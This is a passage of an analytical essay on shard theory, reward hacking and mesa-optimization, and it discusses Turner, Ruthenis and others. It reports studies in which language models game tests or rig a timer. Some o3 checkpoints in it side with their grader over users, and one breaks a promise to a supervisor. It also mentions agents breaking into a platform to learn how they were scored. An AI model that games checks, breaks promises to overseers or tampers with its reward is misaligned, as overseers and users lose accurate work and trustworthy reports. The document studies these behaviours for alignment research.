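By 2025 language models often cheated on programming tasks, for instance by writing code that detected the tests and returned the expected answers. Researchers call this reward hacking, and people began asking Turner whether it refuted his essay. He replied that the term covers two kinds of behaviour. In specification gaming, a model finds an unintended way to produce output that scores well. In reward optimization, it tries to raise the reward signal for its own sake, for example by overwriting the program that computes it. He thinks nearly everything observed so far is specification gaming, which his essay was not about.

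The usual definitions of reward hacking partly support Turner. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* describes one under which a model is reward hacking if it does something undesired that scores highly under the reward function used to train it. A model can meet that definition whatever its goals are. Turner also cites an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead its model Claude, step by step, towards editing its own reward function. Claude did so in only 8 of about 33,000 trials.

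But the distinction fits poorly with his own 2022 definition. A model that reliably fakes a passing result when it could have written a working program is choosing reward over the task, and the definition didn't require the model to tamper with anything or even to represent reward. Borderline cases are also easy to find. One model, told to make a program run faster, changed the timer to report zero. Byrnes would count the timer as an input to the reward function, like a camera, rather than part of the function. That distinction is reasonable, but the model probably didn't make it.

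Turner now accepts that reinforcement learning could strengthen thoughts about reward from the start in language models, which, unlike the baby, already have a concept of reward. He considers reward optimization more likely than he used to, though he still predicts that it won't arise spontaneously. He would count himself wrong if a model from ordinary reinforcement learning chose reward without the task more than 70% of the time in a wide range of situations, and also tried to influence the reward signal itself.

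His account of what reward does to a network has held up well. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, first trained a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, to follow a written set of rules, including rules against causing harm and gaming evaluations. They then rewarded it for breaking those rules, which taught it to cheat on programming tasks. The same reward training, applied to the original model without the rules, raised its cheating on one set of impossible tasks from 3% to 38%.

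The experimenters also rewarded models for answering harmful requests, but only when the request was rewritten as a maths problem. In the original model, the rate of harmful answers to such requests rose from 8% to 82% in 60 training steps. The rate rose somewhat for requests rewritten as code, and barely at all for requests framed as a scene in a story. One would expect this uneven spread from shared parameters, and it looks a good deal like a shard. However, the experimenters had penalised harmful answers to the plain requests, so they built in some of the narrowness.

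### Models that side with the grader

None of this shows whether a model takes rewarded actions because they earn reward. A model whose objective is to please its users behaves the same as one whose objective is to please its grader, the automated process that scores its output, as long as the grader rewards what users want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguished the two by changing what models believed about the grader.

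Researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on about 9,200 invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards single quotation marks in code and the company's leadership prefers double ones; in the other's, the preferences are reversed. The documents never show a model acting on either preference. The researchers gave both copies ordinary programming tasks. If each copy uses its own grader's preferred marks more often than the other copy does, the model favors the grader's preference over the leadership's. Changing only the model's beliefs about the grader would not have been enough, because a model might assume that users want whatever the grader rewards.

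The main subjects were four checkpoints (saved stages) from a reinforcement-learning run for OpenAI's o3, taken before any safety training. Their tendency to side with the grader, averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, grew during the run. When the documents described a conflict between users and leadership, or between either of them and an invented European law, the results changed comparatively little during the run. This makes it less likely that later checkpoints were simply better at absorbing documents.

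In another test, the model could finish a task only by using a tool that it had promised a supervisor not to use. The late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time if the documents said that the grader rewards finishing tasks and leadership wants honesty, and 9% of the time if they said that the grader rewards honesty and leadership wants tasks finished. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. The effect of the model's beliefs about the grader thus grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Before reading any documents, the late checkpoint broke its promise about as often as it did when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing.

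Højmark and colleagues also tested models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat by editing the tests for their code. In gpt-oss-120b, a larger relative of Khursheed's model, this training raised the average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points on one matter of coding style. In Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so gpt-oss-120b, at least, seems to have learned something broader than how to edit tests.

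These results count against the view that reward remains a minor concern for trained models. Language models can learn to act on their beliefs about what earns reward, and in some settings those beliefs determine whether they keep a promise. But the results fall short of Turner's test. A model that uses the grader's favourite quotation marks still completes the task, as does one that breaks a promise in order to finish it. The study doesn't distinguish wanting approval for its own sake from wanting it for some further purpose, and nobody tested across a wide range of situations whether the models would take reward and leave the task undone. In one transcript that comes closer, a user asked for an odd number, a note in the prompt indicated that the grader rewarded even ones, and a late checkpoint disregarded the user. The researchers chose that transcript as an illustration, so it shows that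 this can happen but not how often.

The measured tendency also varied with the setting. It rose clearly on short programming tasks and in the promise test, but less consistently on longer programming exercises and on tasks that included a moral dilemma. Højmark and colleagues therefore treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a particular range of situations. Shard theory can describe this as a shard that forms around the grader's approval and becomes active when a task resembles training. The shard's own objective would be close to the base objective. If more of the model's work resembled its training, the shard would be active more of the time, and the model would differ less from a reward optimizer.

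Other evidence points the same way. OpenAI researchers reported in March 2026 that o3 and newer models reasoned more about how tasks were graded or overseen as reinforcement learning went on, even in games. According to a passage quoted in *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, an essay critical of that work, successful reward hacking remained very rare in training over the same period, so the models can't have learned to reason this way mainly by being rewarded for cheating. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, worked with Redwood Research to investigate the OpenAI agents that broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026. It found that the agents' main aim seemed to be learning how their test was scored, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

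The o3 results come from a single training run and from checkpoints that OpenAI never released. In the discussion of *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, a reader noticed that the released o3 scored lower than the checkpoints and concluded that later safety training probably caused the drop. Safety training may have weakened the model's interest in its grader, or it may have taught the model that graders reward not showing that interest. In either case, the model would behave the same way whenever it believed that somebody was grading it.

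## How would shard theory do without an objective at each level?

A model that works to please its grader is close to the goal of one well-known alignment plan. Christiano described the plan in an interview that Turner quotes at the start of *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*. Developers would find an objective that captures what people want, then build a system that has internalized it and pursues nothing else. Christiano said he mostly uses "outer" and "inner" alignment for the two steps of such a plan, because he doesn't think anyone can look at a system and say which part is which.

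Turner thinks that either step may be harder than alignment as a whole, and that neither is necessary. Hubinger, who helped introduce the terms, had already conceded part of this. He wrote that the biggest mistake in the terminology was assuming that developers would first look for a loss function that is itself aligned and then try to produce a model that optimizes it. A loss function is a score that developers train a model to lower, just as they train it to raise reward, and Turner treats the two alike in his argument.

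### Turner's argument

The case against the split rests on three premises:

1. A loss function changes the circuits in a network. It doesn't state a goal for the network to adopt.
2. Training builds many separate influences on decisions, which are active in some contexts and not in others.
3. An agent made up of such influences can act for the sake of things in its world model, such as diamonds or people, without caring what score a grader would give its plans.

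Turner concludes that designers need neither a loss function that would be safe to maximize nor a system that maximizes it.

His essay doesn't discuss optimizers inside optimizers, but one can extend its conclusion to them. The regress needs two objectives at every level, one to pass down and a learned one that may differ from it. If the loss function specifies no goal and the trained system has no single goal, that pair doesn't exist. The extension works best for parts that form inside a network during training, such as the rescue robot's route-finder. It works less well when a coding agent trains a second system to do a job, because the agent then wants something from that system and may not get it, even if the want comes from many shards.

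Turner still needs the trained system to value what its designers want. The two-step plan gets there by making the base objective match what the designers want, then making the system's values match the base objective. But the system could come to value what the designers want even if the base objective matched neither. Turner's example is a trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs and starts by giving it a treat for lifting its front paws. She doesn't care about lifted paws, but the treats get her closer to the dog she wants. Udell makes the same point about children. Parents could try to design a childhood in which even a child of unlimited genius could never earn praise for anything regrettable, but this would be a strange way to raise a child.

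### How much the chisel explains

The claim that a loss function shapes circuits is hard to dispute, since the training code does this. Pope's example is GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI trained only to predict text. A user can easily get GPT-3 to pick out hard examples for its own future training, whereas a system that wanted to keep its prediction error low would pick easy ones.

The older description, in which training produces networks that score well, is still a useful approximation. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, compares it to Newtonian mechanics, which physicists still use although they have a more accurate theory. Turner himself recommends the older description for chess, where a developer can reward winning without asking what a network would learn from a reward for capturing a queen.

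The dog example is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the trainer's last rewards do match what she wants. She starts by rewarding lifted paws but ends by rewarding the dog for standing up. Turner thinks that rewards late in training may not matter, because a superintelligent system that didn't want to change could secretly set its own learning rate to zero. This applies only to systems with that much control over their own training. In OpenAI's o3 run, the model's tendency to side with its grader grew as reinforcement learning went on, so later rewards can still change what a language model pursues.

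### Diamonds and opinions about diamonds

Suppose developers want an AI to make diamonds, and they train it to search for plans that a very smart simulated person would expect to yield many diamonds. If the training succeeds completely, the AI cares about this person's expectations and not about diamonds. To the AI, a plan that fools the person is then as good as a plan that works, and it may be easier to find. Turner is 95% confident that any grader like this simulated person would give some plans high scores for reasons unrelated to diamonds, because a superintelligent system would be searching through an enormous number of possible plans.

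The damage depends on the kind of errors the grader makes. Suppose each plan's score is its true value plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves of the same width. On average, half of the winning plan's lead over an average plan is then error. Searching more plans still helps, because the best-scoring plan out of ten has a true value about 1.1 standard deviations above average, and the best out of a billion about 4.3. But if huge errors are much more common than hugely valuable plans, nearly all of the winning plan's score in a long search is error, and its true value falls back towards the average. Turner in effect expects errors of this kind.

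He also argues that no physical grader can be safe to maximize. The grader has to be a machine that outputs a number, and an AI that can affect the world can raise the number by altering the machine. Penalties for tampering don't help if the AI cares about the long run. Suppose honest work scores 100 points a day for 1,000 days, or 100,000 in total. Tampering takes ten days and is penalized 10,000 points a day, but the AI can then set its score to a million a day for the remaining 990 days, for a total of about 990 million.

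Christiano requires less of reward than Turner supposes. In comments on a draft of the essay, he said that reward only has to correlate with the value of an action well enough that, in the situations the AI can reach, the AI can't predict where the two differ. This is still hard to achieve if the AI is smarter than the people who set the reward.

An agent that cares about diamonds can still make errors, because it has to predict which plan will produce the most diamonds, and a wide search will tend to find plans about which it is too optimistic. But when it suspects a mistake in its forecast, it has a reason to correct the mistake, because acting on a bad forecast would leave it with fewer diamonds. An agent that wants high scores has a reason to leave its grader's mistake alone and exploit it. Caring about diamonds themselves is therefore a real advantage, but Turner only conjectures that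 agents made of shards would have this advantage in general, and he says in a footnote that he doesn't yet know how more sophisticated shards behave. An agent need not care about a grader's output, but the o3 results show that a model can come to care about its grader without anyone intending it.

### The agent that consults the evaluator

In a comment that Turner quotes, Charles Foster discusses what an inner-aligned agent would look like inside. He criticizes a picture in which an agent makes decisions through a smaller agent that consults an evaluator, a part that scores plans but isn't an agent itself. Foster asks how the smaller agent decides what to do with the evaluator. At some point, he says, a structure that is not an agent has to decide. He then asks why that structure couldn't explain the original agent's behavior directly, and what the separate evaluator adds.

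Gilbert Ryle, whom neither Foster nor Turner mentions, made a similar objection in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) to the theory that acting intelligently means first considering a rule and then applying it. People can consider a rule intelligently or stupidly, so considering it intelligently would require another act of considering first, and so on without end. Ryle concluded that knowing how to do something doesn't depend on being able to state it. He compares people who use concepts well but can't explain them to people who know their way around their own parish but can't read a map of it.

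However, Foster can't adopt Ryle's whole position. Ryle thought these were questions about concepts, which no one could answer by pointing to a hidden mechanism, but Foster is asking for a mechanism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Gilbert Ryle*, the philosopher Jerry Fodor found it hard to think of an area of cognitive psychology to which Ryle's arguments would not apply. Shards are hidden mechanisms too, so the same objection would apply to them.

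Dennett's reply to the regress fits Foster's comment better, because it allows inner agents as long as they become simpler. But it also helps the picture Foster criticizes. In an old passage that Dennett quotes in Edge's *What Have You Changed Your Mind About?* (2008), evaluators are among the parts a designer starts with. Once an evaluator has scored every plan, the smaller agent only has to pick the largest number, and Dennett would let a machine do that. Nizami, in *Reductionism ad absurdum*, denies that Dennett can reduce the inner agent this way. There is less room for doubt with a neural network, since all its operations are arithmetic.

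Foster's question is harder to answer when there are too many plans to score. If a plan has 20 steps with ten options at each, there are 10²⁰ possible plans, and an evaluator that scored a billion of them every second would need about 3,000 years. Something has to suggest a few promising plans first, and much of the intelligence must lie in choosing which to suggest. Pope and Turner can say that learned habits of thought do this, and anyone who believes in a single inner objective needs such habits as well.

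An evaluator can still help predict behavior, as a chess program's scoring formula helps predict its moves in positions nobody has seen before. Foster's comment shows that an evaluator can't fully explain a choice, but it takes experiments to find out whether a particular network has an evaluator. Shard theory is also incomplete here, because it has no rule for combining bids.

### The evidence from people

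The claim that learned values are plural and contextual rests mainly on evidence from people. Turner's example is a soldier who throws himself on a grenade. The soldier isn't trying to set off any of his reward circuits. Turner infers that past reinforcement built up his concern for his friends, and that he now acts on this concern. A comment on *Human preferences as RL critic values* makes a similar point about heroin. Someone who examined only the commenter's reward circuits would find that heroin is highly rewarding to them, and would miss that the commenter avoids it.

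Turner calls such values "inner alignment failures" relative to the circuits that produced them. Pope concludes that if human values come from an inner alignment failure and exist only in humans, then an inner alignment failure is the only process that has ever produced them. He suggests that developers study which values such failures lead to in different circumstances, then try to cause a failure that gives an AI values compatible with ours.

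The phrase "inner alignment failure" keeps the two-level vocabulary that Turner wants to replace. It means a failure to match a base objective, but on Turner's account a reward circuit doesn't supply one. He admits in a footnote that he no longer thinks in these terms and uses them only to communicate. Using them is fair when arguing with people who accept the split, because by their standards the only known source of human values counts as a failure. But it doesn't describe the brain without objectives. Byrnes's model describes much the same facts with two levels. As Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* summarizes it, the steering subsystem sets goals for the learning subsystem.

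Turner guesses that the human evidence provides about one bit against the outer/inner split. He argues that we would be more likely to find human values arising from inner alignment failures if such failures were a good way to produce them. One bit doubles the odds against the split, so someone who gave it an even chance of being the right approach would now give it a one-in-three chance.

Even one bit may be too much. Whatever values people had ended up with, we would call them human values, so this process couldn't have missed its target. The evidence would be stronger if somebody had wanted a particular result beforehand and then got it. Turner also says that billions of people confirm the pattern, but they all have similar reward circuits, which evolution shaped over millions of years. He rightly sets evolution aside, because he is asking whether people's values match their reward circuits.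 But a developer who wanted to copy the process would have to find reward circuits that work, and evolution found ours through an enormous amount of trial and error.

Turner also describes a woman whose doctors had placed an electrode in her brain to relieve chronic pain. She discovered that pressing a button to stimulate herself felt extremely good, and over two years she lost interest in her husband and children and often spent whole days pressing it. Turner uses the case to show that nobody should want human reward circuits to determine a person's goals. It also shows that ordinary values can give way once someone has experienced a strong enough reward, which Turner's soldier and the commenter who avoids heroin had not.

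In *Shard Theory - is it true for humans?* (2024), Rishika Bose compares the theory with research on how people learn. The theory's emphasis on context fits conditioning well. In one experiment Bose describes, participants had to find circles of a certain color, and some colors earned them money. Those colors then caught the participants' attention immediately, especially in those who released more dopamine, a chemical that the brain's reward system uses. But conditioning is only one kind of learning. People also control their attention deliberately, for example when someone wants a juice box but leaves it alone after remembering that it belongs to a colleague. Bose thinks that most of the ideas behind people's long-term plans come from being told things or watching others rather than from direct experience.

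A commenter with a 23-year career in computational neuroscience said that Bose's explanations matched their own understanding, but thought that shard theory was right about how networks learn by reinforcement and wrong about people, who also choose explicit goals through a separate process. A comment on *What should we think about shard theory* similarly calls it a better theory of animals than of adult humans. Pope and Turner do allow for shards that plan and reflect, so deliberate control doesn't refute their theory. But a goal that someone chooses, remembers and applies to every part of life looks much like an objective represented inside the person.

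Bose also doubts that a dog would learn a person's values from a person's experiences. One reader replied that a dog couldn't have those experiences, and that a learner's abilities matter more than how its brain is built. Deafness, for example, should affect someone's values in the same way whether its cause is in the ear or the brain. If so, the human case may apply to an AI system with a very different architecture, but only so far as its abilities and rewards are like ours.

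### The objection from heritability

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, thinks Pope and Turner are wrong about where human values come from. In *The heritability of human values* (2022), he objects to their assumptions that the cortex starts out more or less randomly wired and that genes supply only crude reward circuits. His evidence is heritability, a measure of how much of the variation between people in a population is associated with genetic differences. He cites a 2015 analysis of 17,804 traits in more than 14 million pairs of twins, which found an average heritability of 49%. He puts political values at about 40%, and lists food preferences, religiosity and moral intuitions as heritable too.

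Pope replied that he would have guessed about 50%. Shard theory is about how genes influence values, and he thinks it rules out only extreme levels of genetic determination. Suppose how much a person likes juice is the sum of two independent factors, the genetically determined strength of their sugar circuit and their experiences with juice. If both factors vary equally from person to person, the heritability of liking juice is 1 / (1 + 1), or 50%, even though no gene refers to juice. Turner gave the example of mathematical ability, which is heritable although our ancestors were never under pressure to evolve it. He suggests that genes affect how well certain brain regions learn.

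Miller also argued that if genes only set up a simple reward system, their influence should fade after birth. But the heritability of intelligence rises from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood. Pope answered that the reward system acts on people throughout their lives. An artificial agent behaves randomly at the start of reinforcement learning, and its behavior depends more and more on the reward function as training continues. Another reader added that the human reward function changes with age, for example when sex drive increases at puberty.

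Miller and Pope also disagreed about what genes can specify. Miller objected to the argument that genes can't locate a learned idea, such as the idea of death. He said that genes don't need to locate a finished spine or retina to build one. But the argument is about things the brain learns, and a spine isn't one of them. Pope also argued that a genome of 3 billion base pairs is too small to specify most of the brain. This argument is weaker because, as one reply pointed out, a short program can produce a much longer output.

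The numbers are open to dispute. Fuentes and Bird (2022) argue that heritability is a correlation and doesn't measure the relative contributions of nature and nurture. In *Highlights From The Comments On Missing Heritability*, Sasha Gusev, a leading critic of twin studies, points out that twin studies count interactions between genes and the shared environment as heritability. Neither point helps decide between Miller and Pope, since genes that worked only through reward circuits could produce either high or low heritability.

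Miller also finds that growing up in the same home typically makes people hardly more alike once their genes are accounted for. This is more awkward for shard theory, because if reinforcement shapes values, one might expect siblings to become more similar when the same parents praise and punish them. Shard theorists can answer that siblings have different experiences, and that small early differences may grow. But this answer makes it harder to believe that a trainer can reliably produce the values she wants, since parents try for years and seem to have little lasting effect. AI developers do have far more control than parents, because they write the reward function and choose all the training data.

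### The match that remains

Chan agreed that the outer/inner split is not particularly clean, but thought it still helped to organize research. For example, in a proposal for training AI called Debate, two AI systems argue while a person judges. Some researchers can work on making such a scheme judge well on average, while others study how to prevent inner misalignment without first having to specify human values. Chan also thought it plausible that training doesn't need a perfect grader, only an overseer that is smarter than the system it oversees and improves along with it. Turner objects that the overseer would have to correctly grade every plan the system is smart enough to consider.

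Chan's defence doesn't depend on what is inside a network, because dividing the work between people who improve the training signal and people who study what networks learn from it could be useful even if every trained network were a collection of shards.

Turner doesn't claim that alignment becomes easy without the split. He says the bottleneck is to understand how outside signals, such as a reward whenever an AI makes someone smile, turn into internal structures, such as caring about people's happiness. Designers still need the system's behavior to match what they want in situations that training didn't cover, which machine-learning researchers would call a problem of generalization. One reviewer of Turner's essay accepted that loss functions only chisel circuits, but concluded that this makes alignment harder because developers have even less control over the result.

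Turner reconstructed an exchange with Hubinger, who approved it as a reasonable account of his views, about an AI that learns to find gold coins in mazes. A person watching through one-way glass rewards the AI whenever it seems to have touched a gold coin, and a convincing video on the glass could fool this person. Turner says that this doesn't matter as long as training has produced an AI that cares about gold coins, because it will have no interest in fooling anyone. Hubinger agrees in principle, but expects that in practice he would need more training data to rule out an AI that also cares about silver coins, and possibly one that deceives. The grader therefore no longer has to be safe to maximize, but it still has to tell gold from silver often enough for the AI to learn the difference.

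Punishing bad behavior can also teach the wrong lesson. Turner imagines an AI that already cares about people and must not leave its laboratory without permission. Its trainers test it with a scene in which it believes someone outside is dying and asking for permission would take too long. The AI goes to help, and the trainers penalize it. The penalty makes the AI less likely to leave the laboratory but may also make it less likely to help dying people. To find out whether it does, the trainers would have to know what the network learns from the penalty, which they can't work out from the penalty alone.

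Turner's version of the problem allows more room for error. If an AI values both people and paperclips, he expects it to choose plans that are good for both, so not every value would have to be right. Similarly, a shopper who likes apples and bananas can buy both on one trip. But he thinks an AI's concern for people would be too weak to do us any good if it fell below some threshold. He compares such a weak value to his own urge to avoid spiders, which is active only when he sees one and which he might decide to get rid of through therapy.

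It is unclear how well anyone can predict what a given training history will produce. Chan described small networks that learned the same arithmetic task from the same data with the same settings, differing only in their random starting points. The networks solved the task by combining waves of a few frequencies. Three of the four networks he trained used four main frequencies and the other used three, while an earlier network had used five. This difference may be harmless, since the networks were all doing the same sum. Chan also cited work by McCoy and colleagues on BERT, an early language model, in which the random seed and the order of the training examples affected how copies of the model handled unfamiliar cases.

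Turner didn't expect a precise theory of such things before it was needed, but he thought there were easier discoveries to make first. He wrote in 2022 that he would become more pessimistic if about a year went by without experiments confirming an insight that the chisel picture had made possible.

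## Does planning inside the agent bring the nested objective back?

Unlike a system that only has habits, a system that plans can work out useful actions for situations it has never met, so designers need to know what it is planning for. Shard theory faces this question too, because the baby in Pope and Turner's example grows up to have a planner, and they think that some of her shards learn to use it. Turner has written out an imaginary candy shard as a list of rules, one of which makes getting candy a subgoal for the planner when hunger is above 50, the sugar level is below 6 and candy seems obtainable.

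A planner that looks for ways to reach a goal is close to what Hubinger and colleagues meant by a mesa-optimizer. Shard theory may therefore remove the single objective from the agent as a whole but reintroduce objectives inside it.

### Three robots and one definition

Suppose a delivery robot recharges itself at a charger in a locked cupboard, and the key is in a drawer down the corridor. Engineers could end up with at least three versions of this robot.

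The reflex robot has a rule for each step. If its battery is low and it sees the drawer, it opens the drawer. If it sees the key, it picks up the key, and if it is holding the key and sees the cupboard, it unlocks the door. The robot does no search of its own, so it isn't an optimizer as Hubinger and colleagues define the term, even though someone watching might think it had planned the whole trip. They add that a purely tabular system, which learns the right output for every input separately, can never be a mesa-optimizer. The reflex robot has no mesa-objective, but it can do the wrong thing in a building where its rules don't fit.

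The shard robot has a planner with no goal of its own. A low battery activates a shard that sets the planner's target to a full battery, and a parcel on the tray activates another shard that sets the target to delivering the parcel to the right desk. The single-goal robot also has a planner, but its target is always to deliver as many parcels as possible this year. It recharges only because it can't deliver anything with a flat battery.

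The single-goal robot is a standard mesa-optimizer. The shard robot, which resembles the agents in Pope and Turner's theory, is harder to classify. Whenever it plans, it searches and represents the target of the search. It therefore meets the 2019 definition, which doesn't require an objective to stay the same over time.

It is less clear what the shard robot's mesa-objective is. If it is the current target, it changes many times a day, and it makes little sense to ask whether "battery full" matches a reward for delivering parcels. The mesa-objective could instead be the whole pattern of which contexts set which targets. Training produced that pattern, and it can be wrong, for example if the robot always leaves to recharge with an urgent parcel on its tray. But the pattern is spread over many shards, and the planner never uses it as a score. Under the definition, then, the shard robot has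 an objective at every moment, but designers mostly need to make sure that the pattern determining these objectives is right.

### From heuristics to a planner

Thane Ruthenis, an alignment researcher who considers shard theory basically correct, describes in *Value Formation* (2022) how training might produce such a planner. The agent starts with heuristics that each recommend an action in response to some part of the situation, without representing why the action helps. Together, the heuristics earn at least half of the available reward.

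At first, each heuristic has its own knowledge, so a circuit that detects cats has no connection to one that detects mice. But a cat nearby changes the chance that there is a mouse nearby, so the agent predicts better if it pools what its circuits have learned into a shared world model. Heuristics can also work against each other, so training builds a common channel that carries a signal of how strongly each one is active. These strengths can be on different scales. If one runs from 0 to 10 and another from 30 to 500, the first loses whenever the two heuristics conflict.

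Ruthenis assumes that the environment is too complicated for fixed heuristics alone, and that training eventually adds general-purpose search. The term comes from John Wentworth's earlier essay *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (2022). In Ruthenis's version, the search takes the world model and a problem, which is a set of features of the world and their target values. It returns the actions that would bring the features as close as possible to those targets. The same search can work on "battery: 100%" and "parcel: desk 4". Because it tests actions in the world model rather than in the world, a poor model leads to poor plans.

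### Why training might not aim the search at reward

Ruthenis doubts that training would produce an agent that searches only for reward and so has the base objective as its mesa-objective. A trained agent may have no concept of whatever determines its reward, just as people in the Stone Age had no concept of genes.

Even if the agent has a concept of reward, its heuristics contain practical knowledge that its world model lacks. A search aimed directly at reward would bypass that knowledge. Suppose, for illustration, that the heuristics earn 50% of the available reward alone and 55% with some help from the search, while a search that replaced them would earn 30% at first and 90% after long development. Training that proceeds only by small improvements will reach 55% and may never reach 90%. Ruthenis adds that a target built around reward could take many updates to construct. The search would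 contribute nothing in the meantime, so training would not begin constructing the target.

In a related argument from 2019, Hubinger and colleagues wrote that when training improves each part of a system given the state of the others, it tends to develop the parts with the fewest dependencies first. An agent that pursues proxies only has to model how its actions affect the proxies, while one that pursues the base objective also has to model how the proxies affect that objective. They therefore expected agents to become competent at pursuing proxies first and perhaps better aligned later. Ruthenis is more pessimistic about the later stage, arguing that once the agent's goals agree with reward in 95% of cases, making the agent more capable will usually increase reward more than correcting the other 5%.

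This is a good argument against the idea that training replaces all the heuristics with a search for reward, but a weaker one against the idea that reward becomes one target among several. A language model already has a concept of being graded, so training could add a heuristic that makes the grader's approval the target whenever a task looks like a test, and leave the other heuristics unchanged. The o3 checkpoints that sided with their grader more on some kinds of task than on others would fit this description.

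### Heuristics that steer the search, and search that reads them

Ruthenis thinks training will instead connect the search to the heuristics, which can then steer it. They can set the problem that the search tries to solve, as when someone in pain can think only about stopping the pain. They can bias the search while it runs, as when a frightened person flinches away from any plan that involves what she fears. They can also override the result, as when someone staggers back from a sudden threat whatever he had planned. An agent at this stage is much like the shard robot, though it still has a few reflexes.

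So far the search receives the heuristics' recommendations but not the knowledge behind them. Training could rewrite every heuristic in a form that the search can use, but this would take many steps for each one. Ruthenis expects training to instead make the search better at working out what the heuristics do, because that is probably quicker. The search can record when each heuristic activates and what happens next. It can also run imaginary situations through the world model and record which heuristics activate.

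In the comments on the essay, Ruthenis gives the example of someone camping in a forest who hears crunching noises at night and feels alarmed without knowing why. If she later realizes that the alarm protects her from animals, she can do things that the alarm alone could never lead her to do, such as telling her children what she has learned or avoiding a campsite beside a waterfall that would drown out the noises. Her reaction to one kind of sound has become an explicit goal of not letting predators surprise her, which she can pursue by day and in places without crunching leaves.

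Ruthenis expects the search to set problems for its own later runs and to merge such goals into a few general ones. But inferred goals affect the regress even before they merge. A target set by a heuristic lasts only while that heuristic is active, whereas a goal that the search has inferred and added to the world model can remain a target in any context. The inferred goal is also a guess about what the heuristic was for. A heuristic for playing chess refers only to chess, whatever reward produced it, so the search would infer the goal of winning at chess, not of earning that reward. The inferred goal could therefore differ both from what the heuristic does and from what training rewarded.

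### Turner's replies

Turner praised the essay but disagreed with much of it. He suspected that heuristics controlled the planning machinery from the start, in which case training would never have to connect the two. He also saw no reason for the heuristics to lose control later. He thought shards that had become more general would direct the planner, including any attempt to work out what other shards were for. He distrusted arguments about what training would favor. Ruthenis replied that the essay considered only which small step would help next.

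Turner's most specific objection was that Ruthenis's formula optimizes exactly, returning the actions that bring the world as close as possible to the target. He gave the example of someone who wants an ice cream in her hand within three hours. If her planner worked this way, he wrote, she would end up with plans such as spending all her money on hiring friends to buy ice cream from different places. He expects a planner to be itself a set of useful heuristics, which might check recent memories for relevant facts or suggest five possible outcomes for the shards to rank. He now treats any "max" or "min" in a theory of motivation as a warning sign.

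Ruthenis conceded that the formula was somewhat misleading. A problem also includes how long to think about it and how good the plan has to be, and the rest of the model doesn't depend on finding an exact minimum. Ruthenis pointed to Wentworth's example of planning a trip to the grocery store. The shopper starts with her calendar, because free time is scarce, and prefers a time when she will be going home afterwards, because frozen food has to go in the freezer. She then chooses a store near wherever she will be, without ever comparing complete plans.

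In their original essay, Pope and Turner had similarly suggested that human planning is more like greedy heuristic search, which keeps making small improvements to one plan, than the tree search that programs such as AlphaZero use. Turner later sketched a planner of this kind in code for an agent that values diamonds. It starts with an empty plan and generates five possible changes. It adopts the first that leads to more diamonds according to the world model, and repeats this until none of the five changes helps. After 20 improvements, it has looked at about 100 plans at most, so it is far less likely than an exhaustive planner to come across a plan that scores well only because of a freak error.

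However, a greedy planner can still have an objective. Hubinger and colleagues count gradient descent as an optimizer, and it is greedy too. In Turner's sketch, the diamond shard scores each plan's predicted results, and the planner keeps changes that raise the score. Turner would reply that the shard guides the search, and that the agent isn't looking for the plan the shard would score highest. That may be a good reason to expect fewer disastrous plans, but the 2019 definition of an optimizer requires only a search that favors high scores.

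It is hard to say how crude a planner can be and still count as a mesa-optimizer. *Searching for Search* points out that the 2019 definition has clear examples, but that nobody really knows what "search" covers in general. Whether a baby who compares two ways of reaching her juice contains a mesa-optimizer depends on where one draws the line. Either way, she can reach the juice by a route that nobody rewarded.

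### The key and the charger

Suppose the shard robot's battery is down to 15%, and the low-battery shard sets the planner's target to a full battery. The planner works backwards from that target. The robot has to get to the charger, which requires opening the cupboard, which requires the key in the drawer. Having the key becomes a second target, and the planner gives the drawer's location to a route-finder as a third. Each target is nested inside the one before, and the arrangement looks like Peter Barnett's maze.

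But Barnett's route-finder had a preference of its own, for squares far from the start. The shard robot's route-finder has no preference between places until the planner gives it one. The subgoal "key in hand" also comes from the planner, which derives it from the target of a full battery and what the world model contains about cupboards, then holds it in working memory. If the robot finds the cupboard open, the next round of planning won't produce that subgoal. Training shaped the shard, the planner and the world model, but it didn't have to make the robot value keys, so the subgoal has a target but no separately learned objective.

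In *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing* (2025), Wentworth and David Lorell illustrate such subgoals with a cook who cares only about baking a chocolate cake and has run out of cocoa powder. The cook values getting cocoa only as far as it helps with the cake. People usually drop such subgoals effortlessly. As *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* observes, they don't usually drive to the supermarket if they know the chocolate is gone.

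Suppose the planner prefers short trips, but the robot also has a key shard, an attachment to keys that makes any plan that includes picking up the key as attractive as if the trip were *b* meters shorter. The trip to the charger is 20 meters by way of the drawer and 6 meters directly. When the cupboard is locked, only the longer trip works, so the robot takes it whatever *b* is. When the cupboard is open, the robot goes straight to the charger if *b* is less than 14 and fetches the useless key if *b* is more than 14. For a purely temporary subgoal, *b* is 0. The extra distance the robot will travel for a useless key measures how far the key has become an end in itself.

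A mistaken belief can produce the same detour. A robot that wrongly expects the cupboard to be locked will fetch the key, but unlike a robot with a *b* of 50, it will stop if someone shows it the open door.

Temporary subgoals can still do damage. Wentworth and Lorell argue that subgoals come with implicit constraints, because pursuing one should not make the others much harder to achieve. The cook, for example, has no reason to get cocoa in a way that ruins the eggs. These constraints protect the single-goal robot's parcels, because that robot recharges in order to deliver them, but they protect the shard robot's parcels less well. If only its low-battery shard is active, the quickest plan might include dumping a heavy parcel in the corridor, and the parcel shard can bid against that plan only if it becomes active during planning. The constraints don't protect anything unconnected to either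 robot's targets, such as a person standing in the way.

### When a subgoal outlives its caller

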